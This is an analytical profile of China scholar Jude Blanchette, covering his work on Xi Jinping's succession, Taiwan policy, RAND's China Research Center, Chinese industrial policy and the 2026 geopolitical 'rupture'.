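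He told the commission in 2021 that China had defied predictions of collapse for decades, and that a weak rival can still do damage. An executive at a European company in China had once told him that none of the company's local competitors would last five years, but that it had to compete with them until then.

The idea that Xi was in political trouble spread in the summer of 2018. The legal scholar Xu Zhangrun published an attack on one-man rule, economists complained about state control, and rumours spread that retired leaders would limit Xi's power or remove him. In 2019 Blanchette questioned how anyone would do this, since Xi had close ties to the army and the security services, and anyone who tried to organise against him took an enormous risk. Blanchette expected more censorship rather than a revolt, and warned against mistaking "grumbling" for resistance.

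Blanchette saw no sign that Xi would, as others had hoped, reform the economy once he was secure or turn out to be an enlightened despot like Frederick the Great. Xi had responded to low productivity and an ageing workforce with a technology drive instead of the painful reforms that many people inside and outside China expected.

Blanchette's own position is sometimes close to collapsism. In the 2019 testimony he called the political system "increasingly rigid, restrictive, and thus brittle", which suggests that it will eventually break. He differs from the people he criticises mainly in that he names no date and expects bad decisions at the top rather than a revolt. This makes his view harder to disprove, which is partly a weakness. But the errors he described have persisted. In *China Against China*, Czin (2025) found that observers in Washington still disagreed over whether Xi had nearly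 total power or might be ousted by disgruntled elites at any moment.

### Why the succession became dangerous

In April 2021, CSIS and the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published *After Xi*. Blanchette wrote it with Richard McGregor, a fellow at Lowy who had run the Financial Times bureaus in Beijing and Washington. Foreign Affairs published a version titled *China's looming succession crisis*.

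McGregor and Blanchette did not claim that Xi had destroyed a strong system. Of the three top posts, the 1982 constitution limited only the presidency, the weakest, to two terms. Real power lies with the Party's general secretary and the chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the army, and neither post had a formal term limit. From 1993 the Party gave all three posts to the same man, and the presidential limit came to restrain the other two by custom.

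Leaders also made rules to suit themselves. In 1997 Jiang Zemin used a retirement age of 70 to force out a rival, though he was 71 himself. The handover that brought Xi to power in 2012 was the only one that went fully to plan.

In early 2018 state media began to argue that one person should hold all three top posts: party general secretary, military commission chairman and president. Xi could have kept the posts together by adding term limits to the first two, but he instead removed the limit on the presidency. By then, two younger officials whose careers had marked them as possible successors were no longer in contention. In 2017 the authorities had detained Sun Zhengcai for alleged corruption, and Hu Chunhua had not been promoted to the Politburo Standing Committee.

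McGregor and Blanchette acknowledged the legal scholar Ling Li's objection that the amendment merely let Xi go on hosting foreign guests as head of state. She was right about the law, but their argument is about expectations. When ambitious officials know roughly when the leader will go, they have a reason to wait their turn, and he has less to fear from them. Without a date or an heir, they have less reason to wait, and retiring becomes more dangerous for him. Of China's 282 emperors, about half lost the throne through murder, overthrow, forced abdication or forced suicide, and most of Mao's chosen successors fared badly.

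### Four ways for Xi to leave

The two authors said they would not judge which of their four scenarios was most likely, but in practice they were much less neutral.

Xi might have handed over power at the 2022 Party Congress, the five-yearly meeting that renews the leadership. He had completed many of his reforms, and a predictable exit might have protected him from a coup. But he would have needed an heir strong enough to guarantee his safety, and a leader able to install such an heir has little need to retire. Nobody on the Standing Committee had the right experience. Wang Huning was loyal but had never governed anything, and Premier Li Keqiang had no standing with the army. In a shorter article for the Lowy Institute, McGregor and Blanchette called a handover in 2022 "increasingly unlikely".

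They were right. Xi took a third term as general secretary in October 2022. He was 69 and, according to ChinaFile, exempted himself from a 20-year norm that Politburo members retire at 68 or older. He also pushed Li Keqiang, 67, off the Standing Committee and dropped Hu Chunhua, 59, from the Politburo.

The second scenario was a planned retirement in 2027 or 2032. Xi had said in 2014 that an orderly succession was the best test of a political system, and Jiang and Hu Jintao had both retired safely. But McGregor and Blanchette cited research finding that 41 per cent of autocrats met exile, prison or death within a year of leaving office, compared with 7 per cent of democratic leaders. They thought Xi might protect himself by keeping one of his titles or by first filling the Party with loyalists, and that either way he would keep great power behind the scenes.

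They also argued that an heir for 2027 would almost certainly have to join the Standing Committee in 2022 and be under 63. The only new member young enough was Xi's chief of staff, Ding Xuexiang, who had never run a province. As of late 2026, Xi is still in office with no designated successor, and the next congress is less than a year away. A full handover in 2027 therefore looks improbable, though one in 2032 remains possible.

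McGregor and Blanchette came closest to a forecast on the third scenario, a leadership challenge or coup. They put the chances, "absent a systemic crisis", at "exceedingly small". Plotters would need the army and the security services without alerting Xi, who controls both. The two cited research on more than 10,000 military appointments, which found that he had moved officers he could count on into senior commands. Even a vote against him in the Central Committee, the larger body that formally chooses the general secretary, would need someone to oppose him first without knowing who would follow. But they noted that every leader depends on a coalition, and that a severe slump or a series of mishandled crises could break Xi's.

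The purges since then complicate that last point. Six officers joined Xi on the Central Military Commission in October 2022. By January 2026, when the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, five of the six had been purged or put under investigation. Xi had kept Zhang on at 72, well past the usual retirement age. Xi removed these men without visible resistance, which supports the authors' view that organising against him is extremely hard. But he had picked them himself, so his control of appointments evidently did not give him an officer corps he trusted.

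The fourth scenario was Xi's sudden death or incapacity, for which McGregor and Blanchette gave no odds. Xi was 67, overweight and a former smoker, but they had too little information about his health to say more. Formally, the Central Committee would choose a new general secretary from the Standing Committee, but senior figures would bargain first, and the people Xi had punished would have a chance to act. They listed signs of trouble that outsiders could watch for, such as a missing premier, changed television schedules, internet failures and unexplained disruption to flights.

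They considered a long illness worse than death, since everyone would have to prepare for both Xi's recovery and his death. The constitution has a rule for replacing an absent president, but no public procedure covers an incapacitated general secretary or military chairman. The purges have probably made this scenario more dangerous by removing commanders who would have to keep the army steady while civilians bargained.

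The Asia Society's *Xi Jinping's Succession Dilemma* praises *After Xi* but makes a firmer prediction. It argues that Xi will probably rule until he dies and will not name an heir far in advance, and that rival networks and easily manipulated Party rules make an orderly succession unlikely. Some of his policies would continue whatever his record. Events so far favour this view over the four scenarios in *After Xi*, which are given without probabilities.

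Blanchette has become less certain about how long Xi intends to rule. In 2019 he told the commission that Xi "intends to remain in power for life". *The CPC under Xi*, a book chapter he wrote after Xi's first decade in power, calls the length of Xi's rule unknowable and "likely undecided". The later position is easier to defend, because abolishing a term limit allows Xi to stay in power but does not prove that he has decided to rule until he dies.

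### Taiwan and the case for delay

A Chinese leader in a hurry could be dangerous for Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. In "Xi's Gamble," Blanchette doubted that Xi would try to seize it by 2027, the Chinese army's centenary. He argued that even a successful invasion would leave Xi occupying a hostile population for years, and that the attempt would wreck nearly all his other plans. The political scientist Oriana Skylar Mastro was more worried. Her essay in the same issue of Foreign Affairs, "The Taiwan Temptation," explained why Beijing might resort to force after decades without open war.

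By the autumn of 2022, those in Washington who feared a Chinese invasion of Taiwan were winning the argument. The head of the US Navy had warned that China might be preparing to invade before 2024, and members of Congress agreed with him. In *The Taiwan Long Game*, Blanchette and Hass (2022) tried to calm the alarm. Foreign Affairs published the essay online in December, ahead of its first print issue of 2023.

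They accepted that the United States had good reasons to strengthen its military position, but they objected that both powers had come to believe that only a military settlement could answer the underlying questions about Taiwan. According to the summary of the Sinica Podcast's *The best solution for Taiwan is no solution*, they treat Taiwan as "a strategic problem with a defense component". They thought it wiser to "kick the can down the road", since no settlement would satisfy everyone. The host of The China Project's *The best solution in Taiwan is no solution* quoted that line with approval.

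Blanchette and Hass addressed diplomacy in *Building International Support for Taiwan*, a February 2024 CSIS brief written with Lily McElwee, the Freeman Chair's deputy director. It drew on four meetings in 2023 with experts from ten countries, including India, Nigeria, Japan and Germany. They argued that deterrence could prevent an invasion but not end the dispute, and that neither side had a viable military solution. China would struggle to govern a conquered democracy, and no realistic amount of American or Taiwanese force would make the CCP give up a goal so basic to its claim to rule.

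Many of the experts reported people in their countries saw the United States as a main cause of the tension. Hass said at the launch that Washington's story of good guys and bad guys was "genuinely contested" elsewhere, according to Radio Free Asia's *US must better engage allies on Taiwan*. The authors therefore advised American officials to talk more about trade and stability than about shared democracy or sovereignty. Almost half the world's container ships passed through the Taiwan Strait in 2022, and one estimate put the cost of a war at nearly $10 trillion.

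They recommended a public tracker of Chinese military, economic and cyber pressure on Taiwan, run by a non-governmental body outside the United States so that people would believe it. They also wanted American commanders to stop offering different dates for an invasion. Such warnings had started useful debates in some countries but had also scared investors away from Taiwan. Repeated false alarms could also lead governments to ignore a real warning.

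Taiwan's representative office in Washington paid for the brief, as the document states. The office has an interest in the subject, which is how to win Taiwan more friends, although much of the advice concerns American mistakes. Rumi Aoyama of Waseda University, a member of the task force, disagreed with part of the diagnosis. She thought many governments keep quiet about American policy because they want peace in the region, and that China's propaganda has little to do with it. She wanted Washington to offer Beijing visible reassurance.

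The authors saw a further weakness in the economic argument. A government that fears the cost of a crisis could press Taipei to give in. The authors replied that the Taiwanese would not submit without a costly struggle. That may be true, but a distant government could still convince itself otherwise.

The most serious objection to this approach came from The Scholar's Stage's *We Can Only Kick Taiwan Down the Road For So Long* (2022), which accused Blanchette and Hass of assuming that decisions in Washington set the pace, when Beijing and Taipei can force the issue too. Blanchette's own work on Xi makes this harder to dismiss, because delay works only if Xi accepts it. He had contrasted Xi with Mao, who told Richard Nixon that China could wait 100 years for Taiwan, and had written that on many issues Xi "appears to want final resolution on his watch".

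The navy chief's date passed without an invasion, which supports Blanchette's dislike of deadlines but is little guide to the years ahead. He and Hass have since returned to the question they had put off. From the autumn of 2025 they brought together former officials and scholars who had served in five administrations, from Clinton's to Biden's. Hass and Blanchette (2026) reported in *Adapting US Taiwan policy for a new strategic reality* that the group had discussed what outcomes the United States wants in the Taiwan Strait and whether its present policy can achieve them.

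## The move to RAND and the China Research Center

Shortly before Blanchette left CSIS, a colleague interviewed him for a farewell podcast, *The Exit Interview*. He looked back at what China watchers had predicted correctly and what they had missed. His next job was to build up expertise that the field often lacks.

When RAND announced Blanchette's appointment on 5 December 2024, it said the new China Research Center would add to RAND's existing work in three areas: China's internal politics and how its leaders make decisions; domestic problems, including social, economic, demographic and environmental challenges; and non-military competition with the United States, such as diplomacy and investment in science and technology. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, hoped Blanchette's knowledge of Chinese politics would help policymakers in the United States and allied countries understand China better.

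RAND grew out of a research project for the US air force, and its China work is known mainly for studies of the Chinese military, though it had always covered other subjects too. RAND's *Tang Institute for U.S.-China Relations* describes an older programme that paid for research on health insurance for the elderly and the growth strategies of Chinese companies, as well as nuclear and conventional deterrence. Readers have downloaded translated reports from RAND's Chinese-language website more than 250,000 times since 2012. RAND's clearest gain in hiring Blanchette was a specialist in the Party itself.

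The Cyrus and Michael Tang Foundation funded that institute and an earlier post, the Tang Chair in China Policy Studies, so RAND has two Tang Chairs. According to RAND's *International Chairs*, Blanchette's chair includes leading the centre, while Jennifer Bouey holds the older one and works on subjects such as education and health. Both chairs are in the Global and Emerging Risks division, which also has chairs for Russia, Korea and Israel, and one for strategy and diplomacy that covers the effects of artificial general intelligence on national security.

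In its fundraising appeal, RAND is more ambitious than in its announcement, calling for a "generational investment in understanding China" comparable to the one it made in understanding the Soviet Union.

Blanchette is also a senior advisor at Macro Advisory Partners, a firm that advises clients on geopolitics. He did similar work at Crumpton Group before joining CSIS.

### DiPippo, Staats and the cost of industrial policy

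The centre's associate directors are Gerard DiPippo and Jennifer Staats. Staats ran the East Asia and Pacific programmes at the US Institute of Peace, which Congress founded to work on preventing conflict, and earlier served on the White House's National Security Council, according to ORCA's *Dr. Jennifer Staats*. DiPippo, who works on the Chinese economy, is the lead author of a long study of industrial policy that RAND published in June 2026. The study covers many of the same topics as Blanchette's "CCP Inc." project, but Blanchette did not co-write it.

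In *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026) sort the Party-state's methods into 18 instruments and five channels: public budgets, finance, the real economy, the Party's ties to firms, and activity overseas. They find that under Xi the aim has shifted from growth and catching up with richer countries towards national security, self-reliance and leadership in new technologies. The policy has brought impressive gains in technology, manufacturing scale and secure supply chains.

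Their most useful finding is about who pays for industrial policy. From about 2021–22, local governments had less money for subsidies, but Beijing wanted to keep supporting its favoured industries without letting the budget deficit grow much as a share of the economy, so it has increasingly relied on state investment funds, targeted loans, tax breaks and rules about what buyers must purchase. A subsidy shows up in a government's accounts, but if a hospital has to buy a more expensive Chinese scanner, the hospital bears the cost, and nobody may ever count it as industrial policy. A fall in recorded subsidies could therefore look like a cut in state support when the state has only shifted the cost elsewhere.

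DiPippo and colleagues are also harder on the government guidance funds than Blanchette was when he likened their planners to venture capitalists. Commitments to the funds have grown dramatically since 2014, but the local funds have suffered from corruption, short-term thinking and rules that tie investments to particular places. Unlike a venture capitalist, who can invest in the best company anywhere, a city official who has to invest locally may have no good company to choose. Many of the investments may therefore fail without a few great successes to make up for them.

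They also worry that centralisation will suppress the local experiments behind many earlier gains. And industrial policy does nothing to fix weak demand at home. If Chinese output keeps growing faster than domestic demand, the surplus has to go abroad, where governments respond with tariffs and subsidies of their own. Low inflation in China makes this worse. Adjusted for differences in inflation, the yuan has fallen against other currencies since 2021, which makes Chinese exports cheaper still.

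DiPippo had already worked on the same questions for AI. *Full Stack*, a 2025 paper on RAND's list of his publications, considers whether China's industrial policies will achieve Beijing's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and how Washington should view them. *AI Race* (2025), a RAND newsletter summary, acknowledges some waste in the Chinese effort. These conclusions come from one of Blanchette's colleagues, and Blanchette himself has written much less about AI.

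### How strong is China?

A month after he joined RAND, Blanchette returned to an argument he had been making since at least 2021, that Americans misjudge China because they misjudge their own country. Blanchette and Hass (2025) begin their *Foreign Affairs* essay, *Know Your Rival, Know Yourself*, with earlier scares about American decline. The Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite set one off in 1957, and Soviet expansion set off another in the 1960s. In the 1980s, Washington feared that American industry could not compete with Japan's. Even in 1992, just after the Soviet Union collapsed, the *Harvard Business Review* ran an article called "Is America in Decline?"

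The latest scare combines fear of a stronger China with doubts about American democracy. Blanchette and Hass take both concerns seriously, but they object to an exaggerated picture of China that hides its weaknesses and leads Americans to undervalue their own advantages.

The history supports the case against alarm less than it first appears to. The United States did outlast the Soviet Union and Japan's boom, but it had also responded to its rivals. The year after Sputnik, Congress paid for more science education and foreign-language teaching, the kind of spending Blanchette had asked for in 2019. Exaggerated fear can produce good policy or bad, so the case against alarm has to rest on what Washington would do out of alarm.

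Kurt Campbell, a deputy secretary of state under Joe Biden, and Rush Doshi, who worked on China at Biden's National Security Council, made nearly the opposite case in the same magazine later in 2025. They thought the recent talk of Chinese decline had made Americans complacent about China's size. The United States cannot match China's industrial base by itself, so they wanted Washington to pool its markets, technology and military production with those of its allies.

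Much of this disagreement is about what to measure. In dollars, China's economy has lost ground to that of the United States since 2021, but part of that loss comes from the same weak prices and cheaper yuan that DiPippo and colleagues say have made Chinese exports more competitive. A shipyard can build as many ships as before even if they are worth less in dollars. But factory output is a poor guide to whether a government can pay for pensions, keep its young people in work or recover from a property slump. Campbell and Doshi's measure is better for judging a long war or a trade fight, while Blanchette and Hass's is better for judging whether China will overtake the United States in general.

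China's restrictions on rare-earth exports in 2025 strengthened Campbell and Doshi's side of the debate, because a country can do a lot of damage to a rival with a larger economy if it controls something that rival cannot quickly replace. The rare-earth market is small by value, but manufacturers need rare earths for magnets, motors and weapons, and China dominates the supply.

Scobell and He (2026), writing in the Washington Quarterly, divide the participants in this debate into those who warn against underestimating China, those who think others exaggerate the threat, and those who want to "right size" it. They accuse all three groups of an "obsession with Chinese capabilities" and of giving too little thought to what Beijing intends to do with them. A shorter version, *Half right, all wrong*, warns that a strategy built mainly on capabilities is likely to misread China's behaviour.

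Blanchette and Hass's essay belongs with the "right size" group and, as a comparison of national strengths, is open to the complaint, but Blanchette's work as a whole is much less open to it. He has spent most of his career studying what Chinese leaders believe and want, sometimes with more confidence than the evidence allowed, as with Xi's sincerity about Marxism. That record also suggests why other analysts prefer to count ships. Intentions have to be inferred from speeches and appointments and can change quickly, whereas shipyards are visible by satellite and a navy takes years to build.

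### What Xi knows

Blanchette gave his fullest recent account of those intentions in Trivium China's *Jude Blanchette on How China Views “The Rupture” in Global Politics* (2026), an interview from late February. The interviewer, Andrew Polk, was friendly and had worked with Blanchette at The Conference Board, which Blanchette joined in 2015, and later on the CCP Inc. studies.

Blanchette's most striking change of view concerned the information Xi receives. In "Xi's Gamble", five years earlier, he had said that nobody dared tell Xi his methods were failing. Now he dismissed as a caricature the idea of Xi "up in the castle keep", cut off from reality by frightened subordinates. He thought Xi had an "imperfect but broadly realistic" picture of China. Beijing still made tactical corrections, which suggested that information was reaching him, and the Party has several separate channels for passing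 reports upward.

He also warned against treating every bad policy as proof of bad information. Chinese leaders have talked for years about raising household consumption but have done little to achieve it. Blanchette did not think poor information explained this, though outsiders often assume that Xi doesn't understand the problem. Polk suggested that the leaders may want something else. This is a sensible correction, and it weakens the argument of "Xi's Gamble" more than Blanchette acknowledged. If Xi roughly understands the downsides of his policies and pursues them anyway, better advice would not change much.

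Blanchette conceded that the claim that Xi is badly informed is hard to disprove, because outsiders cannot see what reaches him. For the same reason, no one can properly test the new view that he is fairly well informed. A correction shows that some information arrived, but not how late it came or how much officials had removed.

He made an exception for Taiwan. The purges had left Xi almost alone on the Central Military Commission, and Blanchette said outsiders did not know who was advising him or what they told him. This is a large exception because a mistake about the army's readiness could start a war. He expected the wider system to get worse too. He guessed that Xi would stay on after the next Party Congress, in 2027, and that another round of appointments would leave even less room for people with different ideas.

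### A cautious party in a disorderly world

"The rupture" in the interview's title comes from a speech that Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, gave at Davos in January 2026. Carney argued that the old international order had broken, rather than being in transition. Blanchette agreed, and said the causes included Brexit, Trump's two elections, Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a new wave of Chinese exports, AI and Trump's threats to take Greenland. He said people could see one order ending but didn't know the rules of the next.

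Xi calls this "changes unseen in a century", a phrase that entered official language in the mid-2010s. Many foreigners take it to mean that the East is rising and the West declining. Blanchette thought it had first meant something close to that, along with a belief in technological revolution, but that officials now used it to talk about danger as well as opportunity.

In his view, Beijing is "small-c conservative". It keeps arrangements that benefit it, even when a change might bring more, because it fears what it cannot foresee. Once someone else upsets an arrangement, Chinese leaders coolly look for what they can gain. Polk objected that most governments of large countries behave this way. Blanchette replied that leaders matter too, and pointed to Mao during the Cultural Revolution and to Trump, whose large bureaucracies did not make them cautious.

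This description of the Party differs sharply from the one in "Xi's Gamble", which portrayed a leader in a hurry. Both descriptions can be right if Xi takes risks mostly at home, where he controls the police and the newspapers, and avoids them abroad, where he has much less control. Blanchette did not draw that distinction, but his examples fit it. When American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, China lost a friendly government and did very little in response. Venezuela supplied about 4 per cent of China's energy imports, by Blanchette's figure, mostly to small independent refineries that Beijing wanted to consolidate anyway. He did not expect China to do much for Iran either. Russia was the exception, since China had increased its help with satellite surveillance and drones and had faced few further consequences in Europe.

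Blanchette said Chinese leaders were both prepared for the rupture and as confused by it as everyone else. Years of preparing for a hostile world had made Xi look prescient, but his government still had to deal day to day with an unpredictable American president and with threats to an international order under which China had grown rich. Blanchette dismissed the Chinese complaint that the United States had always tried to contain China, saying that if so, it had done "the most ham-fisted job possible".

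Blanchette was more original in arguing that Beijing "dramatically underestimates" how far it is driving the collapse of an order that has served it well. Around the time of the 2016 election, economists were documenting the "China shock", the loss of American manufacturing jobs to Chinese imports. Blanchette believes that anger over trade with China helped both Trump and Bernie Sanders, and that something similar is now happening in Europe. He also praised a paper by the legal scholar Mark Wu on how poorly the World Trade Organization handles an economy that is part state and part market, the problem behind CCP Inc.

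Blanchette's argument is strong on trade but weaker on Greenland. He noted that Trump cited a Chinese threat to justify annexing the island, and doubted anyone would have thought to use that justification in early 2017. But he also said the Chinese knew that fear of their influence in the Arctic was not Trump's real reason, which would make China an excuse rather than a cause. Blanchette acknowledged that he might be exaggerating China's role and thought it would take 10 to 15 years to judge.

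### Technology and AI

AI is a minor subject in Blanchette's public work. His 2021 remarks concerned Xi's hopes for the technology and the jobs that automation might eliminate. In the Trivium China interview he named AI as one of the forces behind the rupture. ChatGPT had brought it to public attention, he said, and within a few years people were thinking entirely differently about its power to disrupt. His example was a report that had shaken stock markets that week. He had never heard of Citrini, the firm that published it, and he described the report as science-fiction speculation. The episode is better evidence of investors' nervousness than of anything about AI. Blanchette did not compare Chinese and American models or chips.

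Blanchette also argued that Xi cares about new technology in general because it gives China a chance to overtake Western companies. Those companies already dominated the older industries, where China would have had to catch up, but nobody had yet established such a position in emerging fields. Blanchette thought Chinese leaders had understood earlier than Americans how deeply these technologies would affect politics at home and abroad. His explanation works very well for electric cars, where China could skip a century of experience with petrol engines, but less well for AI, because it depends on advanced chips, an industry that American companies and their partners already led.

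Self-reliance is the other half of Xi's technology policy, and Blanchette thought recent events had strengthened China's belief in it. During the trade fight of 2025, Beijing successfully used export controls against the United States. The controls also hurt European companies. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, Blanchette heard in many private meetings how badly the rare-earth controls had shocked Europeans. European companies were behind American ones in the queue for Chinese export licences, and even a generous supply would not make Europeans forget that China could cut it off. He estimated that ending the dependence would take a decade of extraordinary investment, and he did not see the political will for it.

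China was by then using the same weapon against Japan. Blanchette expected Beijing to keep this "loaded gun on the table" because it was too effective to give up. That effectiveness may not last, though, because every government that has watched China cut off supplies has a reason to pay for mines and refineries that would otherwise lose money. This resembles the spiral of insecurity that Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai described in 2022.

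### Trump's year of summits

Blanchette has acknowledged that his record on Trump is a reason for modesty. In mid-2025, while the US and Chinese governments were fighting over export controls, he thought Trump was unlikely to visit Beijing the following April. He had read too much into the mood of that summer, and later told Trivium China, "I think I underestimated how much Trump wants the deal."

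When he said this, the US Supreme Court had just struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under an emergency-powers law. Blanchette's Chinese contacts were not sure the ruling helped Beijing, even though it removed tariffs China had wanted gone and weakened Trump ahead of his visit. They had adapted to Trump raising tariffs when he was angry, and they worried about what he would do instead. The replacement tariffs could also be worse for China, because tariffs under ordinary trade law take longer to impose and are politically harder for the next president to remove.

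He thought China would treat Trump's visit as the first of three or perhaps four meetings in 2026, with no need to settle everything at once. The two sides could fairly easily agree on soybeans, energy and some Chinese investment in the United States. At a minimum, Beijing wanted a year of stability. Beijing would consider it a real success if Washington also relaxed some export controls, or if Trump said something new about Taiwan, such as that he opposed its independence.

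The first part of that forecast has held up. CSIS's *Assessing the Trump–Xi Summit*, a podcast with Blanchette's successor Edgard Kagan, described Beijing's push for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and said the two leaders were preparing to meet again later in the year. Blanchette did not expect the meetings to change the underlying relationship much. Without Trump, he said, it looked "deeply and structurally competitive", and a collision at sea or another accident could undo a year of careful diplomacy.
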